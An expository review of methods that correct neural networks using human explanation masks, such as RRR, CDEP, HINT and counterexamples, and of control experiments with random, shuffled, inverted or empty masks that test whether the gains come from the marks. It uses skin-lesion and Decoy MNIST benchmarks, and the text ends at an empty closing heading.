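# Sanity checks for methods that correct neural networks with human explanations

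## How human explanations are used to correct a neural network

Ordinary training pairs each example with a label, such as "benign" or "malignant", and adjusts a neural network until its outputs match the labels. Explanation-based training corrects the network by also having a person mark which parts of an input are relevant to the answer and which parts the network should ignore. This extra information, called explanation feedback, usually takes the form of a feedback mask that marks each pixel, word or other feature as relevant or irrelevant. Sanity checks replace the person's marks with random, empty or deliberately wrong ones to test whether the improvement depends on what the person marked.

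### Coloured patches in skin-lesion images

A common test case comes from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs that many groups use to train cancer classifiers. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses a version with 21,654 images whose diagnosis is certain, 19,372 of them benign and 2,282 malignant. About half of the benign images, but none of the malignant ones, show a brightly coloured patch beside the lesion.

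The patch is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. Many papers call such a feature a "confounder", and call a model that depends on one a "Clever Hans" predictor, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) identifies the patches as colour calibration charts, and measures how far a standard image network depends on them by pasting them into 361 test images of malignant lesions. The prediction switched from malignant to benign for 69.5% of the images, and sensitivity, the share of cancers that the network detects, fell from 0.886 to 0.191. In a clinic, nobody knows the diagnosis when taking the photograph, so a chart can easily appear next to a cancer.

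Better labels would not help here, because the labels were already right. Each diagnosis was based on tissue examination or expert consensus. Someone reviewing the network's predictions for benign lesions with patches would also find almost nothing to correct, since Nauta and colleagues' network classified 99.9% of those test images correctly. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) points out that feedback on labels can correct a model only where its prediction is wrong.

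A held-out test set from the same archive does not expose the problem either, since it contains the same patches. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. Nothing in these images favours shape over location, and the network learns location. It does very well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than chance when the shapes can appear anywhere. The lesion network's specificity (the share of benign lesions it classifies as benign) was 0.750 on the full test set and 0.537 once Nauta and colleagues left out the images with patches.

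The shortcut persists in newer models. Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, built a lesion classifier on verbal descriptions from a current vision-language model, and inserted patches still caused errors on 74.9% of malignant images. Removing the training images in which their method detected patches reduced this to 59.9%.

### The loop of explanatory interactive learning

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) proposed a procedure for detecting when a model is right for the wrong reasons. It extends active learning, in which a program picks unlabelled examples and asks a person to label them. The program also shows its prediction and an explanation, and the person can correct both. Friedrich and colleagues divide the loop into four steps, which would work as follows for the lesion classifier.

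1. Select. The program picks an image, at random or by some rule. A common rule is to pick images on which the model is uncertain, but that would tend to skip benign lesions with patches, where the network is very confident.
2. Explain. The network predicts "benign", and an explanation method produces a heat map of the pixels that contributed. The map is bright over the patch.
3. Obtain. A dermatologist confirms the label and marks the patch as irrelevant.
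4. Revise. The program turns the mark into something training can use and fits the model again.

The loop repeats until the budget for questions runs out or the model is good enough.

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, tried this on a real research problem, detecting leaf disease in sugar beet. Their network reached 99% balanced accuracy on hyperspectral images, which seemed suspiciously high for a hard task. Heat maps showed that it was using the agar under the leaf samples. After correction, accuracy on the ordinary images fell to 95%. When the researchers replaced the background of the test images with the average colour of the training images, the uncorrected network scored 50% and the corrected one 82%.

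Much of the published work does not collect explanations from people. Rieger and colleagues made their patch masks with an algorithm that cut each image into regions of similar colour and a filter that picked out the regions that differed strongly from a typical light skin tone. For their benchmark tests, Schramowski and colleagues simulated an annotator who never makes a mistake. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) note in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* that most existing datasets have no marks at the level of pixels or words, so it is unclear where a non-interactive method would get its feedback.

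### How attributions work

The heat map in the loop displays attributions, which are scores that estimate how much each input feature influenced the model's output. Three ways of computing them appear repeatedly in this literature.

Input gradients are the simplest kind of explanation. They are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to each pixel, which measure how fast the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. A single backward pass computes the derivatives for every pixel. However, they describe only small changes. When an input is far from the boundary between two classes, the gradient of the predicted probability can be close to zero even for features that matter.

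GradCAM applies the same idea deeper inside a convolutional network. It uses the gradient of the class score to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, where each position summarises a sizeable area of the image. The resulting map is coarse and has to be stretched to the size of the image, so its edges are imprecise.

LIME works for any classifier because it needs no access to the model's internals. It makes many copies of an input, each with random chunks hidden, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's weights are the attributions. LIME is slow, and its explanations can vary between runs because the copies are random. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) reports rough laptop timings of 1.54 seconds for one LIME explanation of a digit image and 0.000045 seconds for one input gradient.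 That difference matters if training has to recompute the attributions at every step.

When Friedrich and colleagues compared the three methods' maps on the same networks, they found some that pointed in opposite directions. This is a difficulty for the whole approach, which depends on faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. Ross and colleagues state that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then forcing them to match expert knowledge should bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge too.

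### Penalising wrong reasons

The most common way to use a feedback mask is to add a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. In the general form that Rieger and colleagues give, the loss is

$$L_{\text{pred}}\big(f_\theta(X),\,y\big)\;+\;\lambda\,L_{\text{exp}}\big(\text{expl}_\theta(X),\,\text{expl}_X\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $X$ the inputs and $y$ the labels. The first term is the ordinary prediction loss. The second is the explanation penalty, which compares the network's attributions, $\text{expl}_\theta(X)$, with what the person specified, $\text{expl}_X$. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the explanation penalty relative to the prediction loss.

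Ross and colleagues introduced the version that most later work builds on, known by their title as "right for the right reasons" or RRR. Their penalty is

$$\lambda_1\sum_{n,\,d}\big(A_{nd}\,g_{nd}\big)^2,\qquad\text{where}\quad g_{nd}=\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\big(\log \hat{y}_{n1}+\dots+\log \hat{y}_{nK}\big)$$

The network assigns example $n$ probabilities $\hat{y}_{n1}$ to $\hat{y}_{nK}$ for the $K$ classes. The input gradient $g_{nd}$ is the derivative of the sum of their logarithms with respect to $x_{nd}$, feature $d$ of the example, and measures how strongly that sum responds to the feature. The mask entry $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the person marked the feature as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so unmarked features contribute nothing. Squaring makes positive and negative influence count equally, and the outer sum runs over every feature of every example. The full loss also includes the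 usual prediction loss and a standard term that keeps the weights small.

For a lesion image, $A$ is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. The penalty is large when small changes to the patch affect the class probabilities, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. The prediction loss meanwhile pushes the network to find another feature that predicts the label, but the formula doesn't require that feature to be the lesion. After Friedrich and colleagues penalised the patches in ISIC images, the heat maps showed a second shortcut, the dark corners of some photographs.

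Ross and colleagues shrink gradients on irrelevant features rather than enlarge them on relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. The usual method of choosing $\lambda_1$ by validation accuracy is unreliable here, because validation data from the same source contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty and the prediction loss are of similar size.

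One test of the penalty used Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner of each image. The square's shade indicates the digit during training but is random at test time. Without the penalty, the network scored 96% on the original digits and 55% on the decoy version. Training on the decoy version with the penalty, using a mask that marked the squares, brought accuracy back to about the original level.

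Results on the lesion images are much less clear. Rieger and colleagues compared the gradient penalty with their own method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), which splits the network's output into a part due to the marked region and a remainder, then penalises the first part. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of cancers found with the share of alarms that are correct. On test images without patches, the uncorrected model (the same network without explanation feedback) scored 0.56, CDEP 0.61 and the gradient penalty 0.46. Deleting the training images with patches gave 0.59, so most of the gain was available without any penalty. The gradient penalty's low score may partly reflect memory limits, which forced small batches and prevented a wider search for good settings. Friedrich and colleagues, using a 2019 release of the ISIC data, found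 that none of six correction methods beat the uncorrected model's 88.4% test accuracy, although attributions on the patches shrank. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) reported accuracy by group and found that a gradient penalty and CDEP both did better on benign images without patches and worse on the cancerous ones.

Work on such penalties continues, especially for chest X-rays. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, compare several designs and strengths of the penalty. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) handles images with more than one abnormality by penalising the attribution for each abnormality only where it falls outside that abnormality's annotated region.

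### Rewarding right reasons and editing the data

Feedback can also mark what a model should use. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to systems that answer questions about images, which often guess from the wording of the question and make little use of the picture. The method, Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT), uses maps of the regions people needed to see to answer, which were available for about 6% of the data. It ranks the regions of an image once by human importance and once by the gradient of the correct answer's score. Wherever the two rankings put a pair of regions in opposite order, the loss grows by the difference between the pair's gradient scores. Using rankings avoids having to specify how large any gradient should be. Selvaraju and colleagues first tried training the network's built-in attention weights to match the human maps,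 but this did little to reduce the guessing, because later layers could still ignore the regions that received attention.

A reward has the opposite weakness to a penalty, because it encourages the network to use the lesion but doesn't discourage it from using the patch as well. It also requires more knowledge from the annotator, since identifying the right evidence is harder than seeing that a calibration chart is irrelevant. *Right for Better Reasons* (2021), by Shao, Skryagin and colleagues, allows both kinds of mark in one mask, with 1 for features to avoid, −1 for features to favour and 0 for the rest. In the printed loss, however, the mask value is squared, so 1 and −1 have the same effect.

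The remaining strategy changes the training data instead of the loss. Teso and Kersting's method, CAIPI, copies an example, replaces the marked part with random values or with values from other examples of the same class, and keeps the label. Two copies of a lesion image then differ only where the patch was, and both are labelled "benign". If two copies $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ both lie exactly on the margin of a linear classifier with weights $w$, they have the same score, so $w\cdot(\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2)=0$ and the classifier is insensitive to that change in the patch. On a decoy version of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, accuracy rose from 48% to 82% with one such counterexample per training image and to 86% with five. The gradient penalty reached 85%.

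Counterexamples work with any type of model and do not require a faithful attribution during training, but somebody has to be able to edit the shortcut out. Nauta and colleagues painted skin over the patches in the training images and retrained their network. Inserting patches still changed the network's prediction to benign for 33.5% of malignant images, possibly because the new network had never seen a patch. More recent methods generate the edited images automatically. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes one such method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, which tailors the images to the current state of the model. Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five methods in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* and found this one the most consistently effective, though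 Bender helped to develop it.

### What a gain in accuracy leaves open

The usual evidence for all these methods is a comparison with the uncorrected model on test data where the shortcut no longer works. If accuracy goes up, the person's marks may not be the reason, because the corrected model also had an extra loss term and an extra setting to tune, or more training images. Any of these might raise accuracy regardless of where the marks fell. Ross and colleagues mention that a mask of all ones, which singles out no feature, shrinks every gradient and can improve generalisation on its own.

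In one of their smaller experiments, they made tiny images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about three pixels at the top. Penalising the three top pixels improved accuracy for a given amount of training data, and so did penalising every pixel except those three. Both rules were valid in this dataset, so each mask of penalised pixels may have helped by steering the network towards one of them. We cannot tell from accuracy alone whether this happened, or whether a mask in a meaningless place would have helped as much. Finding out requires retraining the network with the same method and different masks.

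## Control feedback and how to read its results

Retraining with worthless masks applies an idea that researchers first used to test heat maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared heat maps of an image's attributions, usually called saliency maps, with the output of an edge detector. An edge detector uses neither the network nor its training data, but its output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps. A map can therefore look like a sensible explanation without containing any information about the network.

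### Randomising the network behind a heat map

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, until no learned weights remained, and compared the saliency map at each stage with the original. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that depends on what the network learned should change in both tests. They point out that if a map stayed the same when the network was trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not have explained anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

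Input gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the input gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, failed both alone and combined with GradCAM. For two other methods, the result depended on how the maps were compared. The signs of the attributions changed almost at once, but the outline of the bird in the photograph stayed visible, so the maps were still similar in absolute value.

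Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accepted the principle of the check but argued that the choice of task had distorted its results. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the maps for trained and untrained networks may both highlight the digit and therefore match, whichever method produced them. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which only part of the image matters. One network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. Another received pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, the Guided Backpropagation maps of trained and untrained networks clearly differed, so the method passed. They concluded that the check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

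Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found problems in both the scoring and the randomisation. A common similarity score for two maps depends on their covariance, which is zero when the maps are unrelated noise. Noise therefore passes with nearly the best possible score, which favours input gradients because they are noisy in deep networks. Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the grass in a photograph, the layers above cannot either, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. In a test that blurs the regions a map scores highest and records how the prediction changes, Guided Backpropagation did much better than input gradients, the reverse of the 2018 ranking. Binder and colleagues recommend using the weight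 test only to detect whether randomisation affects a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One of their versions replaces the similarity score with a measure of how much more complex a map becomes once every layer is random. With this version, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods, and all the methods they tested passed on a pass-or-fail basis, but purely random attributions did not always rank last. The tests remain in use, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the label test as a measure of fidelity.

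Control feedback randomises the person's marks instead of the network. The outcome is the retrained network's accuracy instead of a picture, so similarity scores are no longer a problem. However, randomised marks can still contain useful information, and on some tasks wrong marks may help as much as right ones.

### Seven controls

The table describes the controls for a penalty on the coloured patches in lesion images. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

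| Control | What replaces the real mask | Expected result if the method uses the marks | Rival explanation under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | A mask with no marked pixels | Same accuracy as the uncorrected model | Some other change to the training procedure helps |
| Arbitrary | A patch-sized mark on plain background | Same accuracy as the uncorrected model | A penalty on any region helps |
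| Random, fixed | Random marks that stay the same for each image | No more gain than from a plain regulariser | Any constant set of marks for each image helps |
| Random, redrawn | New random marks in every epoch | No more gain than from a plain regulariser | Noise or general smoothing helps |
| Shuffled | The mask of another image | Less gain than with correct masks | The usual size, shape and position of the marks are enough |
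| Inverted | Marks on everything except the patch | Lower accuracy than the uncorrected model | The method helps whichever way the marks point |
| Plain regulariser | A training term that uses no feedback | Less gain than with correct masks | Anything that stops the network fitting its training data too closely helps |

Friedrich and colleagues describe empty and arbitrary masks as sanity checks because neither should change accuracy. With the gradient penalty, an empty mask makes the penalty zero, so the corrected model's code trains an uncorrected model. But an empty mask does affect training in their version of HINT, where the loss is the squared difference between the network's GradCAM map and a mask of the relevant pixels. An all-zero mask therefore trains the network to produce a blank map.

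An arbitrary mask must cover a neutral part of the image. For their digit images, Friedrich and colleagues used a small rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom rows, away from both the digit and the grey square. Lesion photographs have fewer neutral areas, since the skin around a lesion may carry diagnostic information and the dark corners turned out to be another shortcut. Even a well-placed arbitrary mask may change accuracy a little, because a convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so a penalty in one place also affects its responses elsewhere.

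Random masks turn out to be closely related to plain regularisation. Suppose each mask entry $A_{nd}$ is 1 with probability $p$, independently of the image. For a given network, with $g_{nd}$ again the input gradient, the average penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda\sum_{n,d}(A_{nd}\,g_{nd})^2\Big]=\lambda p\sum_{n,d}g_{nd}^2$$

This is $p$ times the penalty for a mask of all ones, so a random mask smooths the network everywhere. That smoothing can help on its own.

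A network can memorise random marks if they stay fixed, so it matters whether they are redrawn during training. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates this with an extra output that predicts a random label for each image, and a training term that discourages correct predictions. With fixed labels, the term improved generalisation. When the researchers reshuffled the labels every epoch, the extra output stayed at chance level and test accuracy did not improve. Similarly, if fixed random marks raise accuracy and redrawn ones do not, the gain depends on each image keeping the same marks.

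Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested both kinds of random feedback on systems that answer questions about images. Both kinds raised accuracy about as much as human feedback did. For inverted feedback, the researchers replaced each human importance score $s$ with $1-s$.

Inverting the marks is the only control that should harm the model. If accuracy rises anyway, the direction of the marks cannot explain the gain. The result is harder to interpret when the original penalty covers a small patch, because the inverted mask covers almost the whole image and resembles a mask of all ones. Penalising that much of the image has a smoothing effect, which could hide the damage from penalising the lesion. An annotator who confuses relevant with irrelevant features also produces inverted marks, but the damage from such mistakes is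 a question of robustness, which this control is not meant to test.

A plain regulariser can penalise all gradients or large weights. Shrestha and colleagues used a term that pushes the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. If a regulariser improves accuracy as much as correct feedback does, the gain does not require human annotations, although the annotations may still change which features the network uses.

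### Dividing up the gain

Let $a_0$ be the accuracy of the uncorrected model, $a_F$ the accuracy with correct feedback and $a_C$ the accuracy with a control, all on test data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Then

$$\text{total gain}=a_F-a_0,\qquad \text{control gain}=a_C-a_0,\qquad \text{feedback-specific gain}=a_F-a_C$$

The control gain and the feedback-specific gain add up to the total gain. The share of the total gain that the control reproduces is

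$$\frac{a_C-a_0}{a_F-a_0}$$

We use this share to compare experiments with gains of different sizes, but it is not an established statistic. It is meaningless when the total gain is near zero. If correct feedback adds 0.2 percentage points and a control adds 0.4, the share is 200%, even though both gains may be noise. Friedrich and colleagues found no gain on the ISIC images, so the share can't be used there.

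Suppose researchers correct a lesion classifier with a gradient penalty. The uncorrected model scores 60% on test images where patches are equally common in both diagnoses, and correct feedback raises this by 20 points to 80%. The researchers then train another group of networks, or arm, for each control.

| Arm | Accuracy (%) | Control gain (points) | Feedback-specific gain (points) | Share of total gain |
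|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Empty | 60 | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| Arbitrary | 64 | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| Random, fixed | 67 | 7 | 13 | 35% |
| Random, redrawn | 67 | 7 | 13 | 35% |
| Shuffled | 72 | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Inverted | 52 | −8 | 28 | −40% |
| Plain regulariser | 66 | 6 | 14 | 30% |

The empty arm shows no gain, so the rest of the training procedure does not explain the improvement. The random masks and the plain regulariser gain 6 or 7 points, which suggests that general smoothing can produce about a third of the improvement. Shuffled masks gain 5 points more than random ones, perhaps because patches tend to lie near the edge of the photograph and the shuffled masks still mark those areas. The last 8 points appear only when each mask is paired with its own image. Inverted masks lower accuracy, as they should if the network follows the marks.

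These differences do not measure separate causes exactly, because the effects of smoothing and well-placed marks may partly overlap. They still show how much the choice of control matters. With only the empty arm, the researchers would report that worthless feedback reproduces none of the gain, and with only the shuffled arm, they would report that it reproduces 60%.

If every control arm except the empty one had scored 79%, the feedback-specific gain would be a single point for each of them, including the inverted masks. It would then be hard to argue that the classifier had learned from the dermatologist's marks.

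### Why shuffled masks can still teach something

In Friedrich and colleagues' digit images, the grey square lies in a randomly chosen corner. Shuffling the masks among the images gives each image a mask for a random corner, which is the right one about a quarter of the time. The wrong masks also mark corners, which never contain any part of the digit.

The penalty shows how much this can matter. Write $G_1,\dots,G_4$ for the sums of squared gradients over the four corners of an image, and suppose the square is in corner 1. The correct mask gives a penalty of $\lambda G_1$. The average penalty with shuffled masks is

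$$\frac{\lambda}{4}\,(G_1+G_2+G_3+G_4)$$

The square still receives a quarter of the original pressure. If the researchers make $\lambda$ four times as large, the average pressure on the square returns to full strength. The other three corners receive the same pressure, but this should do little harm because the network doesn't need them to recognise the digit. Shuffled feedback could therefore reproduce most or all of the gain even though three quarters of the masks are wrong.

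The feedback could still have been useful despite such a result. The annotator showed where the square was in each image and also that corners are irrelevant in general. Shuffling destroys only the information about where the square is in each image. If the square were always in the same corner, the shuffled masks would be identical to the real ones, so the control would test nothing.

The effect is weaker for counterexamples. With a shuffled mask, the program randomises the wrong corner in about three quarters of the new images, and those copies keep the original square and label.

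One remedy is to give each image a mask for a corner that does not contain the square. This prevents masks from covering the square by chance, but it still teaches the network that corners are irrelevant, so it helps to also test an arbitrary mask away from the corners. Another remedy is to control how much the shuffle changes. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) describes a version of this for training one language model on another's choices. Besides an ordinary shuffle, the experiments use a rearrangement that reverses half of the choices but keeps the overall set of chosen words and the difficulty of the prompts the same.

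Written explanations show a similar pattern. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), the prompt contains a few solved examples with explanations. Swapping explanations between examples of the same task had mixed effects, but using explanations from outside the task consistently lowered performance. An explanation attached to the wrong example may still give the model information about the task.

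In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to rate conversations and found that some random word sequences helped when they shared vocabulary with the real explanations. They attribute this to regularisation, but the shared words could also have carried information about the ratings.

### Making the comparison fair

Masks should cover the same area in every arm where possible, because a larger mask makes the penalty larger. Friedrich and colleagues' arbitrary mask has 15 pixels, close to the grey square's 16. An inverted mask would have 768 pixels, 48 times as many as the correct one, so the penalty needs dividing by the number of marked pixels. Even with equal areas, the same $\lambda$ may have much less effect in the arbitrary arm, because an uncorrected network is likely to have large gradients on the shortcut and small ones on an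 empty background.

Researchers should tune $\lambda$ separately for each arm, with the same number of trials, because a value that suits correct masks may not suit a control. Friedrich and colleagues tried values between 0.01 and 1,000,000, picked the one with the best test accuracy for each method and dataset, and used it in all their experiments. If a control gains even with a $\lambda$ that wasn't tuned for it, as happened for one method in their digit benchmark, the evidence against the method is strong. If the control fails, it might have done better with another $\lambda$.

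Choosing $\lambda$ by test accuracy also tends to inflate the reported scores. A cleaner design would choose $\lambda$ on a separate validation set without the shortcut and use the test set only for the final evaluation.

If $\lambda$ is tuned separately for inverted feedback and the search includes $\lambda=0$, tuning will probably select zero whenever the marks do harm, and the inverted arm becomes the uncorrected model. It is therefore worth also reporting the inverted arm at the $\lambda$ chosen for correct feedback.

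Training also involves chance. The random seed determines the initial weights and the order of the examples, so two runs of the same method can give different accuracies. Random controls add the draw of the masks, which should change from run to run. If each arm uses the same set of seeds, one can subtract the accuracies seed by seed and calculate a confidence interval for the difference:

$$\bar D\;\pm\;t\,\frac{s_D}{\sqrt{n}}$$

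Here $\bar D$ is the mean difference over $n$ seeds, $s_D$ is the standard deviation of the differences, and $t$ is a value from the $t$ distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. In the invented example, correct masks outperform shuffled ones by 8 points. With ten seeds and a standard deviation of 4 points, the 95% interval runs from about 5.1 to 10.9, so seed variation alone is unlikely to explain the advantage.

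Many papers report less than this. Friedrich and colleagues give standard deviations over five runs, which describe how much single runs vary. A 95% interval for the mean of five runs would be wider, at about ±1.24 standard deviations. With seven controls, at least one difference may also look significant by chance, so it helps to name the main comparison in advance.

The opposite mistake is to treat "no significant difference" as proof that two arms are equal. Suppose correct feedback beats redrawn random masks by 0.5 points over five seeds, again with a standard deviation of 4. The 95% interval runs from about −4.5 to 5.5, so the difference is not significant, but the data are also compatible with a 5-point benefit from correct feedback.

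An equivalence test deals with this by requiring researchers to decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter. If they choose 2 points, they can call the arms equivalent at the usual 5% level when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and 2. With five seeds, the interval runs from about −3.3 to 4.3, so the result is inconclusive. With 40 seeds and the same mean and standard deviation, it would run from about −0.6 to 1.6, and the arms would count as equivalent.

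Shrestha and colleagues relied on the weaker kind of evidence. They compared relevant, irrelevant and random feedback with Welch's t-test, a standard test for a difference between two means, and obtained p-values of 0.3 or more, which do not establish that the means are equal. The tests also used 5,000 subsets of the test questions, with accuracies averaged over five runs, so they mainly reflect variation between questions rather than between training runs. The accuracies themselves were close, which is better evidence that the content of the feedback made little difference.

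*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026), a study of small language models that try to repair their own faulty programs, applies a stricter rule. Information about the error counts as useful only if it beats both no feedback and a matched placebo, with four attempts per task in every arm. In one experiment, İşcan trained the models on real errors or on errors assigned to the wrong tasks, much like shuffled masks. Training on real errors produced programs that passed the public tests for 8 tasks, the same number as no intervention, and training on mismatched errors did so for 10. İşcan does not claim that the three arms are equivalent, because the study did not test for that.

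## Six correction methods on digits with a planted shortcut

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology to Explore and Guide Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, trained the same small network with six correction methods and gave each method correct, incomplete, arbitrary and empty masks. One method, CDEP, gained almost as much accuracy on digits from arbitrary masks as from correct ones. The arbitrary and empty masks described above come from this benchmark. A revised version appeared as *A typology for exploring the mitigation of shortcut behaviour* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2023).

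### The images and the network

DecoyMNIST, the set of digits with a grey corner square, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The shade of the square predicts the digit only in the training images. DecoyFMNIST adds the same squares to the ten types of clothing in Fashion-MNIST. Because the researchers planted the shortcut themselves, they could use a program to generate perfect masks.

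The network has two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers. Without squares in the images, it classified 98.8% of the test digits and 89.1% of the test clothing correctly. With squares and no feedback, accuracy fell to 78.9% and 58.3%, so a correction method has about 20 points to recover on digits and 31 on clothing. All figures in the benchmark are averages over five runs with different random seeds.

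### What the six methods penalise or reward

Three of the methods use the same kind of penalty but apply it to different attributions. RRR penalises the input gradients of the marked pixels. RRR-G, which Schramowski and colleagues introduced, penalises the GradCAM map at those pixels. In this network, each position in the last convolutional layer responds to an area of 14 by 14 pixels, so a penalty aimed at the corner square also affects the response to nearby parts of the digit.

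RBR, the method of Shao and colleagues, multiplies the input gradient by an influence function, which estimates how much the trained model would change if one feature of a training example changed slightly. With the mask entry $A_{nd}$ and input gradient $g_{nd}$ as before, and $h_{nd}$ for the influence, the penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_{n,\,d}\big(A_{nd}\,h_{nd}\,g_{nd}\big)^2$$

A marked pixel therefore adds to the loss only if the model is sensitive to it and the pixel influenced what the model learned. Influence functions require second derivatives, which made RBR the slowest method. It took 1,009 seconds to train on the digits, compared with 492 for RRR and 96 for the uncorrected model.

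CDEP treats the marked pixels as a group. Its explanation method, contextual decomposition, separates the marked pixels from the rest of the image and carries both parts through the network, dividing each layer's output between them. The final class scores are then a sum:

$$g(x)=\beta(x)+\gamma(x)$$

Here $\beta(x)$ is the contribution of the marked pixels, including interactions among them, and $\gamma(x)$ is everything else. Training pushes $\beta(x)$ towards zero. Rieger and colleagues point out that the decomposition needs only a forward pass, so CDEP avoids the second derivatives that gradient penalties require.

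HINT was originally a method for answering questions about images. Here it rewards the network when its GradCAM map matches a mask of the digit or garment. The sixth method, counterexamples (CE), is CAIPI with random replacement values. It has no explanation penalty, so it has no $\lambda$.

The search selected very different values of $\lambda$ for the other five methods. It selected 1 for RRR-G on both datasets, 10 and 100 for RRR, 1,000 and 0.1 for HINT, and 100,000 for RBR on both. For CDEP it selected 1,000,000, the largest value in the search, so an even larger value might have worked better.

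### Accuracy with useful and useless masks

The tables show the change in test accuracy relative to the uncorrected model, in percentage points, with the standard deviations from the supplement. Incomplete masks mark half of the correct region.

Changes on DecoyMNIST, where the uncorrected model scored 78.9%:

| Method | Correct | Incomplete | Arbitrary | Empty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RRR | +19.9 ± 1.2 | +19.6 ± 1.4 | +3.3 ± 6.4 | +1.0 ± 2.8 |
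| RRR-G | +18.5 ± 1.8 | +9.5 ± 7.0 | −4.2 ± 6.1 | +1.8 ± 3.0 |
| RBR | +20.2 ± 1.2 | +17.2 ± 1.8 | −22.1 ± 39.6 | +1.5 ± 1.9 |
| CDEP | +18.2 ± 1.8 | +17.9 ± 1.4 | +17.8 ± 1.7 | +3.5 ± 4.5 |
| HINT | +17.7 ± 1.5 | +17.7 ± 1.6 | +4.1 ± 9.0 | −0.4 ± 6.3 |
| CE | +20.0 ± 1.3 | +6.7 ± 3.2 | +0.3 ± 3.0 | +0.2 ± 1.3 |

Changes on DecoyFMNIST, where the uncorrected model scored 58.3%:

| Method | Correct | Incomplete | Arbitrary | Empty |
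|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RRR | +31.1 ± 2.9 | +24.2 ± 4.0 | +1.4 ± 4.4 | +1.3 ± 3.9 |
| RRR-G | +20.3 ± 4.2 | +12.4 ± 5.1 | +7.9 ± 4.4 | +0.5 ± 4.0 |
| RBR | +29.3 ± 3.3 | +16.0 ± 4.0 | −37.3 ± 24.5 | +1.4 ± 3.9 |
| CDEP | +18.4 ± 2.6 | +16.8 ± 7.2 | +12.2 ± 4.8 | +6.0 ± 8.7 |
| HINT | −0.1 ± 4.8 | +21.0 ± 4.4 | −3.2 ± 18.2 | −2.3 ± 4.7 |
| CE | +29.4 ± 3.3 | +3.4 ± 3.9 | −1.2 ± 3.9 | −0.4 ± 3.1 |

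RRR behaves as expected for a method that uses the marks. It scores 16.6 points higher with the real masks than with arbitrary ones on digits, and 29.7 points higher on clothing. It also needs little feedback. Marking half of each square worked almost as well on digits as marking all of it, and a few dozen masks were enough to overcome the shortcut. CE also passes the control, but half masks help it much less because the edited copies still show the other half of the square in its original shade.

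For CDEP, the feedback-specific gain on digits is only 0.4 points, so arbitrary masks reproduce 98% of the total gain. On clothing, the feedback-specific gain is 6.2 points and arbitrary masks reproduce 66% of the total. Friedrich and colleagues presume that CDEP fails the sanity check, and question the rationale of a correction method if it doesn't matter what the masks look like. On digits, arbitrary masks produced a model about as accurate as correct masks did, although Rieger and colleagues had warned that wrong explanations, like wrong labels, would produce a wrong model.

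### How firm these results are

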